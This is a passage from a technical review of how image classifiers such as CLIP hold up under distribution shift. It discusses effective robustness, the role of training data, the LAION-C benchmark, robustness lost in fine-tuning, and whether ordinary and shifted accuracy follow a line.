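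Finally, the choice of score can change the conclusion. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) compared 21 models by their plain drop in accuracy. The drop on ImageNet-C correlated at 0.86 with the drop on ImageNetV2, 0.81 with the drop on ObjectNet and only 0.57 with the drop on ImageNet-R. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in effective robustness, likely because models with higher standard accuracy tend to have smaller drops on both ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2. The two drops therefore correlate whether or not any method adds robustness. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the models had similar standard accuracies, but the models range from ResNet-18 to very large networks trained on extra data.

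Their main result, on the choice of corruptions, may be more reliable because it compares sets of corruptions on the same models. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories according to whether training on one helped with another. Sets with three corruptions from every category predicted the drop on ImageNet-R better than ImageNet-C did, with an average correlation of 0.71 versus 0.57. For ImageNetV2 they were worse, at 0.79 versus 0.86. A broader mix of corruptions seems to be a better stand-in for large changes of appearance, although this work does not show that it predicts effective robustness.

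Robustness methods can still improve accuracy on ObjectNet. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) fine-tunes a network to change which parts of an image its predictions rely on. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 35.1% to 41.7%, while accuracy on standard ImageNet fell from 81.5% to 80.3%. Both $\rho$ and $\tau$ should therefore be positive on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the same models' accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.1%, about what one would expect from the loss of standard accuracy alone.

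## Separating robustness from what a model saw in pre-training

In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that extra training data brought only small gains in effective robustness. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images and their captions, showed far larger gains. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the CLIP models lose about 6.

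CLIP may do well on these benchmarks because it learned to recognise objects in conditions it had never encountered, or because its training data included those conditions. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are OOD for a model trained on photographs, but CLIP's 400 million web images probably include many sketches, cartoons and blurry pictures. OpenAI has kept the training set private, so outsiders can't check. Most of the research below instead uses LAION-400M, a public dataset with about as many captioned web images, and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

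### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP consists of an image network $g$ and a text network $h$, each of which turns its input into a vector. The contrastive loss pulls the vector of each training image towards the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. To classify a new image $x$, the user writes a caption $t_k$ for each class $k$, such as "a photo of a lighthouse", and picks the class with the most similar caption:

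$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_k \cos\big(g(x), h(t_k)\big)$$

This is zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled training images for the task. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, give accuracies for CLIP and for an ImageNet model with the same architecture, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16:

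| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet-1k | 79.2 | 66.4 | 38.0 | 28.0 | 33.0 |
| CLIP (2021), zero-shot | 64.4 | 57.8 | 73.5 | 44.3 | 50.5 |

CLIP is 15 points worse on ImageNet and 35 points better on renditions. (ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover fewer classes than ImageNet, so the columns are not comparable with each other.)

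### Training images, captions or loss

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet model in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions used in training, the captions used at test time, and the contrastive loss. Taori and colleagues had already found, in experiments with smaller training sets, that size was an unlikely cause.

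"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolated the effect of captions by using images that had both captions and class labels. For this, 463,622 ImageNet training images were traced back to Flickr and paired with their original titles, descriptions and tags, which contained the class name for 94% of the images. Some models were trained on these images with the captions, as in CLIP, and others with the class labels. Both kinds fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, so the captions added no effective robustness. Training with captions also gave lower ImageNet accuracy, 31.5% compared with 48.7% for class labels. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

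A second experiment kept the images from a CLIP training set but removed most of the language. The set, YFCC-15M, contains about 15 million captioned Flickr images, and CLIP models trained on it have some effective robustness. Fang and colleagues pre-trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to CLIP's 37.9% and 19.9%.

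The remaining two causes also did poorly. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. More than a hundred variations in the test-time captions changed it only as much as mixing in random guesses would. (Random guesses are equally bad on every test set, so adding them makes a model worse while raising its effective robustness.)

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Their experiments are good evidence that the images matter, but they don't measure diversity or identify which property of the images helps. Seeing lighthouses in every kind of weather might help a model with all sorts of unfamiliar pictures, whereas seeing drawings of lighthouses would help with a test set of drawings and perhaps little else.

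### Removing near-copies of the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched the training data for near-duplicates of test images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's validation images, the figures were 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set.

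Accuracy also rose with the similarity between a test image and its nearest training image, which the researchers measured as the cosine between the two images' vectors in a CLIP model. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified 35% of sketches correctly when their nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate. This correlation could be misleading, since a typical drawing of a cat is both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match on the web. The researchers therefore removed similar images from the training data and trained CLIP again.

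They first removed duplicates within LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images. The next step used ImageNet as the standard for how similar training images may be to a test set. For each test image $t_i$, let $s_i$ be its similarity to the nearest image in ImageNet's training set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{IN}}$:

$$s_i = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{IN}}} s(t_i, x)$$

They deleted every LAION image $x$ with $s(t_i, x) > s_i$ for any test image $t_i$. For example, if the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch is above 0.6. The test set is then no closer to the remaining LAION images than it is to ImageNet.

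CLIP's accuracy fell on some of the test sets but stayed high overall. It should have fallen sharply if near-copies explained CLIP's results, so the researchers concluded that similar training images can't be the main explanation, and that other properties of LAION must help CLIP learn good representations.

### Removing whole styles

A year later, the same group reached a nearly opposite conclusion. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes near-copies of test images from other training images in the same style. For example, a training image of an embroidered elephant may look nothing like any picture in ImageNet-R but still help a model recognize embroidered giraffes.

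To identify all the images in the style they wanted to remove, they labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, along with 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. They labelled an image as natural if it kept the fine texture of a photograph and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They put ambiguous images in a third category. They then trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds so that, on held-out data, 98% of the images accepted as natural and 98% of those accepted as renditions were correct.

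At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. By the classifiers' count, renditions also made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 training set, from which the group had deleted everything too similar to six test sets. About 12 million of the original 16 million clear renditions remained, which explains the 2023 result. That experiment tested whether CLIP needs close matches to the test images, but couldn't test whether it needs to have seen drawings at all.

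The group then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, and it did much worse on renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because at least 5% of the images in several, including ImageNet-R, were of the wrong kind. The filtering was 98% precise, so about a million training images could still be renditions or ambiguous. These would help the model on renditions, so removing the style completely may have a slightly larger effect than the one measured.

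The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues found that CLIP's advantage comes from its training images. That advantage doesn't depend on near-copies of the test images, but on renditions, much of it depends on having trained on other renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore call CLIP's apparent OOD generalisation on renditions an illusion. That word is a little strong, because they also found that training on one kind of image helps somewhat with the other.

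This explanation is also limited to renditions. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet consist of ordinary photographs, and CLIP has an advantage there too.

### Predicting shifted accuracy from two ID test sets

Part of CLIP's advantage comes from how effective robustness is calculated. The calculation starts from accuracy on ImageNet, which is in-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. An ImageNet-trained model that gets 60% on ImageNet is weak, but a web-trained model with the same score may be a strong one that hasn't learned ImageNet's particular classes and labelling conventions. In that case the score understates the web-trained model's ability, so the accuracy predicted from it on the shifted test set is too low and the model appears robust.

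Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of in-distribution (ID) test set can reverse which models look more robust. They plotted the ImageNetV2 accuracy of models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC-15M against their accuracy on an ID test set. When the ID test set was ImageNet, the YFCC models looked more robust, because they mostly had higher ImageNetV2 accuracy than ImageNet models with the same ID accuracy. The result was mostly the opposite when the ID test set came from YFCC.

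Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both. If $x$ is accuracy on the first ID test set and $y$ is accuracy on the second, the line becomes a plane:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

Effective robustness is then a model's actual accuracy under distribution shift minus $\beta(x,y)$. LAION and YFCC have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues made test sets by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. They trained dozens of models to fit the plane, some on one dataset and some on mixtures of the two.

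Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the plane has weights $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = \ln 0.5$. In terms of odds, meaning the ratio of right to wrong answers, this gives

$$\text{predicted shifted odds} = 0.5\sqrt{\text{ImageNet odds} \times \text{web odds}}$$

Suppose too that models trained on ImageNet have web odds equal to a quarter of their ImageNet odds. For them the plane reduces to a line on which the shifted odds are also a quarter of the ImageNet odds. Now compare three models:

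| | Strong ImageNet model | Weak ImageNet model | Web model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 80.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Web accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 27.3 | 75.0 |
| Shifted accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 27.3 | 53.0 |
| Predicted from ImageNet alone (%) | 50.0 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Effective robustness, one ID test set (points) | 0 | 0 | 25.7 |
| Predicted from both (%) | 50.0 | 27.3 | 51.5 |
| Effective robustness, two ID test sets (points) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

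The web model's ImageNet odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and its web odds are 75/25, or 3. The square root of their product, 4.5, is 2.12, and half of that is 1.06, which corresponds to an accuracy of 51.5%. Using one ID test set means comparing the web model with the weak ImageNet model, which gives the web model an advantage of nearly 26 points. Using two test sets reduces that advantage to 1.5 points.

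The real results were similar. The table gives averages for 14 CLIP models that Shi and colleagues trained on 15 million LAION images. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy across all 107 models compared that the line or plane explains.

| Shifted test set | Effective robustness, ImageNet only (points) | Effective robustness, ImageNet and LAION (points) | $R^2$, ImageNet only | $R^2$, both |
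|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

Shi and colleagues also tested downloaded OpenCLIP models that they had not used in the fit. Effective robustness fell from 38.9 points to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 to 7.5, so a smaller advantage remained.

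Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers, but their method makes this result too easy to get. The original line leaves out models that might be robust, whereas they fit the plane to the LAION models along with the others. A model's LAION accuracy relative to its ImageNet accuracy is a good indicator of its training data. So if LAION images did make models more robust, the plane could absorb that benefit and leave their measured effective robustness near zero. The OpenCLIP test is only a partial check, since those models trained on the same kind of data.

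The choice of test sets also affects what the number means. If the LAION test set has a share of drawings similar to LAION's, accuracy on it partly measures how well a model recognises drawings. Controlling for that accuracy then removes the benefit of having trained on drawings. This is appropriate for testing whether a model generalises beyond its training data, but not for choosing which one to use. Someone who has to classify cartoons should still prefer the model with 73.5% on ImageNet-R to the one with 38.0%.

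The method also requires knowing each model's training data, which rules out OpenAI's CLIP and most commercial models. A simpler way to test a new robustness method is to start it and the baseline from the same pre-trained weights. Both then have the same exposure during pre-training, so relative robustness measures what the new method added.

### LAION-C

Another approach is to build a test set from images that a web-trained model is unlikely to have seen. ImageNet-C no longer does this, because noise, blur and JPEG damage are common in web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, applied six deliberately strange distortions to ImageNet validation images, each at five intensities:

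- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image in short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

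The dataset merges 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, to make a comparison with people practical. Each broad class has 273 images, and the distorted versions of these images total about 131,000.

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. First, they easily found LAION images that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Second, models do better on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C than on LAION-C, though this is weaker evidence because a distortion can be hard because it destroys information rather than because it is new. Third, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of two image collections' features, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Together, these results make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, but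 they don't show that it is completely new. Photomosaics and glitch art exist on the web, and the code for the glitch distortion was inspired by a public program for making glitch images.

Fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet training images with the same distortions raised its accuracy on images distorted with vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. Most of these images were therefore recognisable in principle, and a model that had trained on this distortion would look extremely robust to it.

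### Comparing models with people on LAION-C

Nineteen students classified distorted images in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image and 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Li and colleagues compared them with 58 vision models and with two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. EVA and EVA-02, published in 2023 and 2024, did best:

| Accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
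|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best human | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
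| Average human | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

The best models beat the best people by more than ten points on average. But people were slightly better on mosaics, and the models' lead comes mostly from the luminance checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object, shapes and stickers, which hide more than 60% of it even at the lowest intensity. Li and colleagues suspect that models use what is left of the background, a spurious correlation that happens to help here. Some of the models also learned by filling in hidden patches of images, so partly covered objects may be more familiar to them than the design intended.

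The figures for shapes and stickers are also the least reliable. For one CLIP model, the main results give 64.4% on shapes, but the breakdown by intensity in the same paper averages only about 12%. Without these two distortions, EVA-02 averages 70.9% and the best humans 63.9%, so EVA-02 still leads, but by less. The human sample is also small. Each participant saw only two distortions, in five blocks of trials each, so only about six people saw each distortion, and the "best human" average combines scores from different people.

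Testing whether a model copes with things it has never seen requires strange images, because a web-scale training set probably contains most of the realistic ones. This answers an obvious objection to LAION-C, that no real camera produces images like these. Prior exposure is a problem only when testing for that ability. A model for use in fog should be tested in fog, and it helps if the model has already trained on a million foggy photographs.

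But the objection does limit what a LAION-C score can show. Success on one odd distortion is weak evidence that a model will handle other unexpected inputs, particularly if it succeeded by using the background. Robustness to older synthetic corruptions was often a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts, and Li and colleagues don't test whether LAION-C is a better one. Its rankings partly agree with those of ImageNet-C. Among 40 models scoring at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means the two test sets put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. LAION-C is thus a reasonable extra test for web-trained models, but a poor substitute for images from the place where someone plans to use them.

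### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

Most people who use a pre-trained model fine-tune it for their own task, and this can erase the robustness it started with. Hwang and colleagues measured the loss with eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C. They fine-tuned a model on one of the eight, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each. If $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the original accuracy on dataset $j$ and $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy after fine-tuning on dataset $i$, the score is the average relative robustness:

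$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

Averaging over all eight choices of $i$ gives one number per model. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 models, all already trained on ImageNet-1k. LAION-2B is a set of two billion captioned images, and ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet database.

| Pre-training data | Average shifted accuracy before (%) | Change (points) | After (%) |
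|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.7 | +1.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | 57.8 | −5.5 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 60.6 | −38.0 | 22.6 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5 | −38.1 | 23.4 |

The two models that were best before fine-tuning were by far the worst after it. The loss also grew with the amount of pre-training data. Among zero-shot CLIP models with a slightly coarser architecture, it was 7.3 points after pre-training on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion. The loss was larger when the fine-tuning set was small, as it usually is in specialised fields.

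However, the size of the collapse depends heavily on the training settings. These results come from stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a standard choice for ImageNet classifiers. When Hwang and colleagues used AdamW, another common optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points and the OpenAI model 5.7, though both still fitted the new data almost perfectly. The models pre-trained on ImageNet changed by less than three points, so the web-scale models still lost the most. But the LAION-2B model kept most of its initial lead, averaging about 57%, well above anything the ImageNet-1k model reached.

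Nobody has yet explained the collapse. One layer of the LAION-2B model changed far more than the others during fine-tuning, but freezing it increased the loss to 50.1 points. Training only a new last layer limited the loss to 2.0 points, though this approach usually fits the new task less well. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, still lost 21.6 points with an equal mix. With 90% of the weight on the original model, it lost 2.4 points, but the researchers chose that proportion by looking at the test results.

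A model's zero-shot robustness is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness after fine-tuning. Anyone comparing pre-trained models for a new task has to fine-tune each one with its own tuned learning rate, then test it on shifted data. If every model is fine-tuned with the same recipe, the comparison may mostly show which model the recipe suits.

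## When accuracy on shifted data follows ordinary accuracy, and when it does not

Effective robustness relies on the straight line that many models' ID and OOD accuracies form on a logit scale, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. On some test sets the accuracies form no line, and on others the models with better ID accuracy do worse on the shifted images. These differences matter for methods that are supposed to stop a network from relying on backgrounds. Such a method can only prove useful on a test set where relying on backgrounds lowers accuracy, and a rising line suggests that this reliance may not lower accuracy.

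### The evidence for a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested the pattern with more than 3,000 models, from random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They compared each model's ID and OOD accuracies on a probit scale, which serves the same purpose as the logit scale. The probit of an accuracy is $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% become 0, 1 and 2.

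| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after ImageNet pre-training | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
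| iWildCam only | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The line relating CIFAR-10.2 accuracy to CIFAR-10 accuracy hardly changed when Miller and colleagues trained on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, tested networks after every epoch, or varied network size and regularisation. More data and longer training raised both accuracies along the same line. The iWildCam result is weaker. They list it among their precise trends, but for models trained from scratch the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

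On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection task with a held-out hospital, ID and OOD accuracy had no linear relationship. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Neither averaging ten training runs of each model nor pre-training on ImageNet removed this spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it. One possible cause is the similarity between patches from the same slide or hospital. Imitating this on CIFAR-10, with a test set built from many altered copies of a few images, also made OOD accuracy more variable.

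### Why a line appears

Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a very simple model of the data. Two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common, and each image is a list of $d$ numbers from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$. That score is also normally distributed, so accuracy depends only on the ratio of its mean to its spread:

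$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

Now suppose that the shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread by $\gamma$, and adds a vector of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ to $\mu$. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

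The last term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with $\Delta$. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ and every classifier falls close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 97.7% ID accuracy gets 91.9% OOD, and one with 84.1% gets 75.8%.

This only works if $\Delta$ is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. An adversary who chooses $\Delta$ after seeing the models can destroy the linear relationship. Pre-training on data that contain information about $\Delta$ can put a model above the line. A spurious correlation that reverses also violates the assumption, because the shift then acts on a feature the classifiers learned to use.

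The shift must also preserve how much images vary in each direction relative to the others. Real images vary more in some directions than in others, so adding equal, independent noise to every pixel changes these proportions. On CIFAR-10 images with such noise, the linear fit between ordinary and shifted accuracy had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. The theory suggests that noise with the same covariance as the images should restore the linear relationship, and with that noise $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This is decent support for the theory, though the theory doesn't explain why fog, a more complicated change than noise, gives such a good linear fit.

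### The case for working on ordinary accuracy alone

Across thousands of models, those with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to be more accurate on shifted data, on satellite images as well as web photographs. Many robustness methods failed to beat standard training on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and FMoW. A study of 172 pairs of datasets, which a later section covers, also reported no trade-off between ordinary and OOD accuracy. These results can seem to show that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice, because if they did matter, the models that fit the training data best would also have learned the most shortcuts and would do worse on shifted data. On that reading, a team with a limited budget should improve its model on the ordinary task and expect OOD accuracy to follow.

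Miller and colleagues are more cautious. They say that researchers should not work only on ID accuracy, and they recommend choosing models by ID accuracy only where the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy holds.

The argument is also incomplete, because a correlation across models depends on how the models differ from each other as well as on the shift. If they all use a shortcut to the same extent, the plot can't show how much the shortcut lowers accuracy on shifted data.

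### A two-feature example

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish ships ($y=1$) from trucks ($y=-1$) using two numbers. The object feature is $y$ plus standard normal noise. The background feature is $cy$ plus independent noise of the same size, where $c$ is how strongly water goes with ships. In the training data $c$ is 0.75. The classifier adds the two features with weights $w_o$ and $w_b$, whose squares sum to one, so that

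$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) = w_o + c\,w_b$$

The classifier with the highest possible ID accuracy puts a weight of 0.8 on the object and 0.6 on the background. The table compares it with two classifiers that rely less on the background, for different values of $c$ in the test set.

| Weights (object, background) | ID accuracy, $c=0.75$ (%) | Slightly weaker, $c=0.6$ (%) | No correlation, $c=0$ (%) | Reversed, $c=-0.75$ (%) |
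|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.96, 0.28 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 83.1 | 77.3 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 78.8 | 63.7 |

When the correlation weakens slightly, using the background still improves accuracy, and the models keep their ID order. When the correlation disappears or reverses, the order flips. The classifier with the best ID accuracy falls behind the one that ignores the background once $0.8 + 0.6c$ is less than 1, that is, when $c$ is below one third. The correlation doesn't have to reverse for this to happen, but it does have to lose more than a fifth of its strength.

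Now take three models that all use the weights 0.8 and 0.6, but the second and third also add random noise to their scores. Suppose the noise reduces the second model's probit accuracy to 80% of the first's, and the third's to 60%. Their ID accuracies are 89.4%, 84.1% and 77.3%. With the background fully reversed, their OOD accuracies are 63.7%, 61.0% and 58.3%. On probit axes, these three points lie on a rising straight line, even though every model loses a lot of accuracy by relying on the background. The only sign of this reliance is that the line is far below the diagonal.

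*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) studies a similar model with one reliable feature and one shortcut. Li stresses that a correlation in the training data, a model's use of that correlation, and failure at test time need not occur together. A plot of in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy shows only the test-time failure, and only as a difference between models.

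### Benchmarks that cannot penalise a shortcut

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in words: the spurious correlation must reverse in the OOD data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. In the two-feature example, the ratio had to fall from 0.75 to below one third.

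Accuracy on the line, the pattern in which accuracy on shifted data follows ordinary accuracy, disappears when the shift makes spurious correlations harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore call a benchmark misspecified if it is supposed to test robustness to spurious correlations but its shift doesn't make them harmful. They audited leading OOD datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line.

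Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a collection of chest X-rays to illustrate the problem. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which is the treatment for it, so a network can learn to look for the tube. That network will also score well at a second hospital if most of these patients are X-rayed after treatment there too. Its accuracy would fall on X-rays taken before treatment, when a diagnosis is most useful.

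Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label, is the standard example of a benchmark that penalises a shortcut. In a common version, colour predicts the label in the same direction in two domains and in the opposite direction in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that baseline methods did well in the first two domains and badly in the third. Adding another domain with the usual direction made little difference, but adding one with the opposite direction removed most of the gap, because colour no longer reliably predicted the label during training. Whether a benchmark penalises a shortcut therefore depends on its training domains as well as its test set.

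By this standard, ImageNetV2, the CIFAR-10 replications and FMoW are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations. They are still useful for other purposes. FMoW, for example, tests whether a classifier of satellite images keeps working in later years, and it can do that even if it is "misspecified" for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

A weak linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy does not show that a benchmark penalises a particular shortcut. The relationship is weak on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise because the noise changes the covariance of the images, and the scatter on Camelyon17 may come partly from its many similar patches. Showing that a benchmark penalises a shortcut requires evidence that the models scoring badly are the ones using it.

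Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building new benchmarks around natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change which features go together. The few datasets they found to be well specified could serve as templates, but a suitable one may not exist for every field.

### Inverse correlations in existing datasets

The two-feature example suggests that an inverse correlation could be missed if the models are too alike. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this had happened with Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained with different seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every one of the ten networks, among the versions trained for different numbers of epochs,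 those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

The range of ID accuracies was narrow, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with an extra loss term that pushes each one to rely on different features. If $g_i$ is one of these layers and $h$ the frozen network's output for an image, the extra term adds up

$$\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

over all images and all pairs of layers. It is large when two layers respond to the same changes in $h$. The resulting models covered a much wider range, and the fall became obvious. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then dropped.

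Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the models given standard training for ten epochs. The falling lines disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. Most researchers train every network for the same number of epochs, so they would see only this band.

They then tried five more datasets, using standard training and familiar methods such as class balancing and mixup, and found inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy, to varying degrees, in four. On Waterbirds, the epoch with the best ID accuracy generally did not have the best OOD accuracy, and the same trade-off appeared between methods. Anyone who stops training when ID validation accuracy peaks will therefore miss the best OOD models. If a robustness method works by giving up some ID accuracy, this selection rule could hide its benefit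 completely.

These results show that inverse correlations exist in datasets people use, but not that they are common. Waterbirds has a planted correlation, so a trade-off there is unsurprising. The clearest pattern on Camelyon17 comes from models that the researchers deliberately trained to differ from one another, and ordinary training produces only a small part of that range. The results still weaken the claim that spurious correlations don't matter, because that claim relied on nobody having seen such a trade-off.

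### Label noise and irrelevant features

A model may also learn to depend on unhelpful features by memorising wrong labels. A wrong label doesn't match what the image shows, so the network has to fit it using details unrelated to the class. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) call these details nuisance features in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

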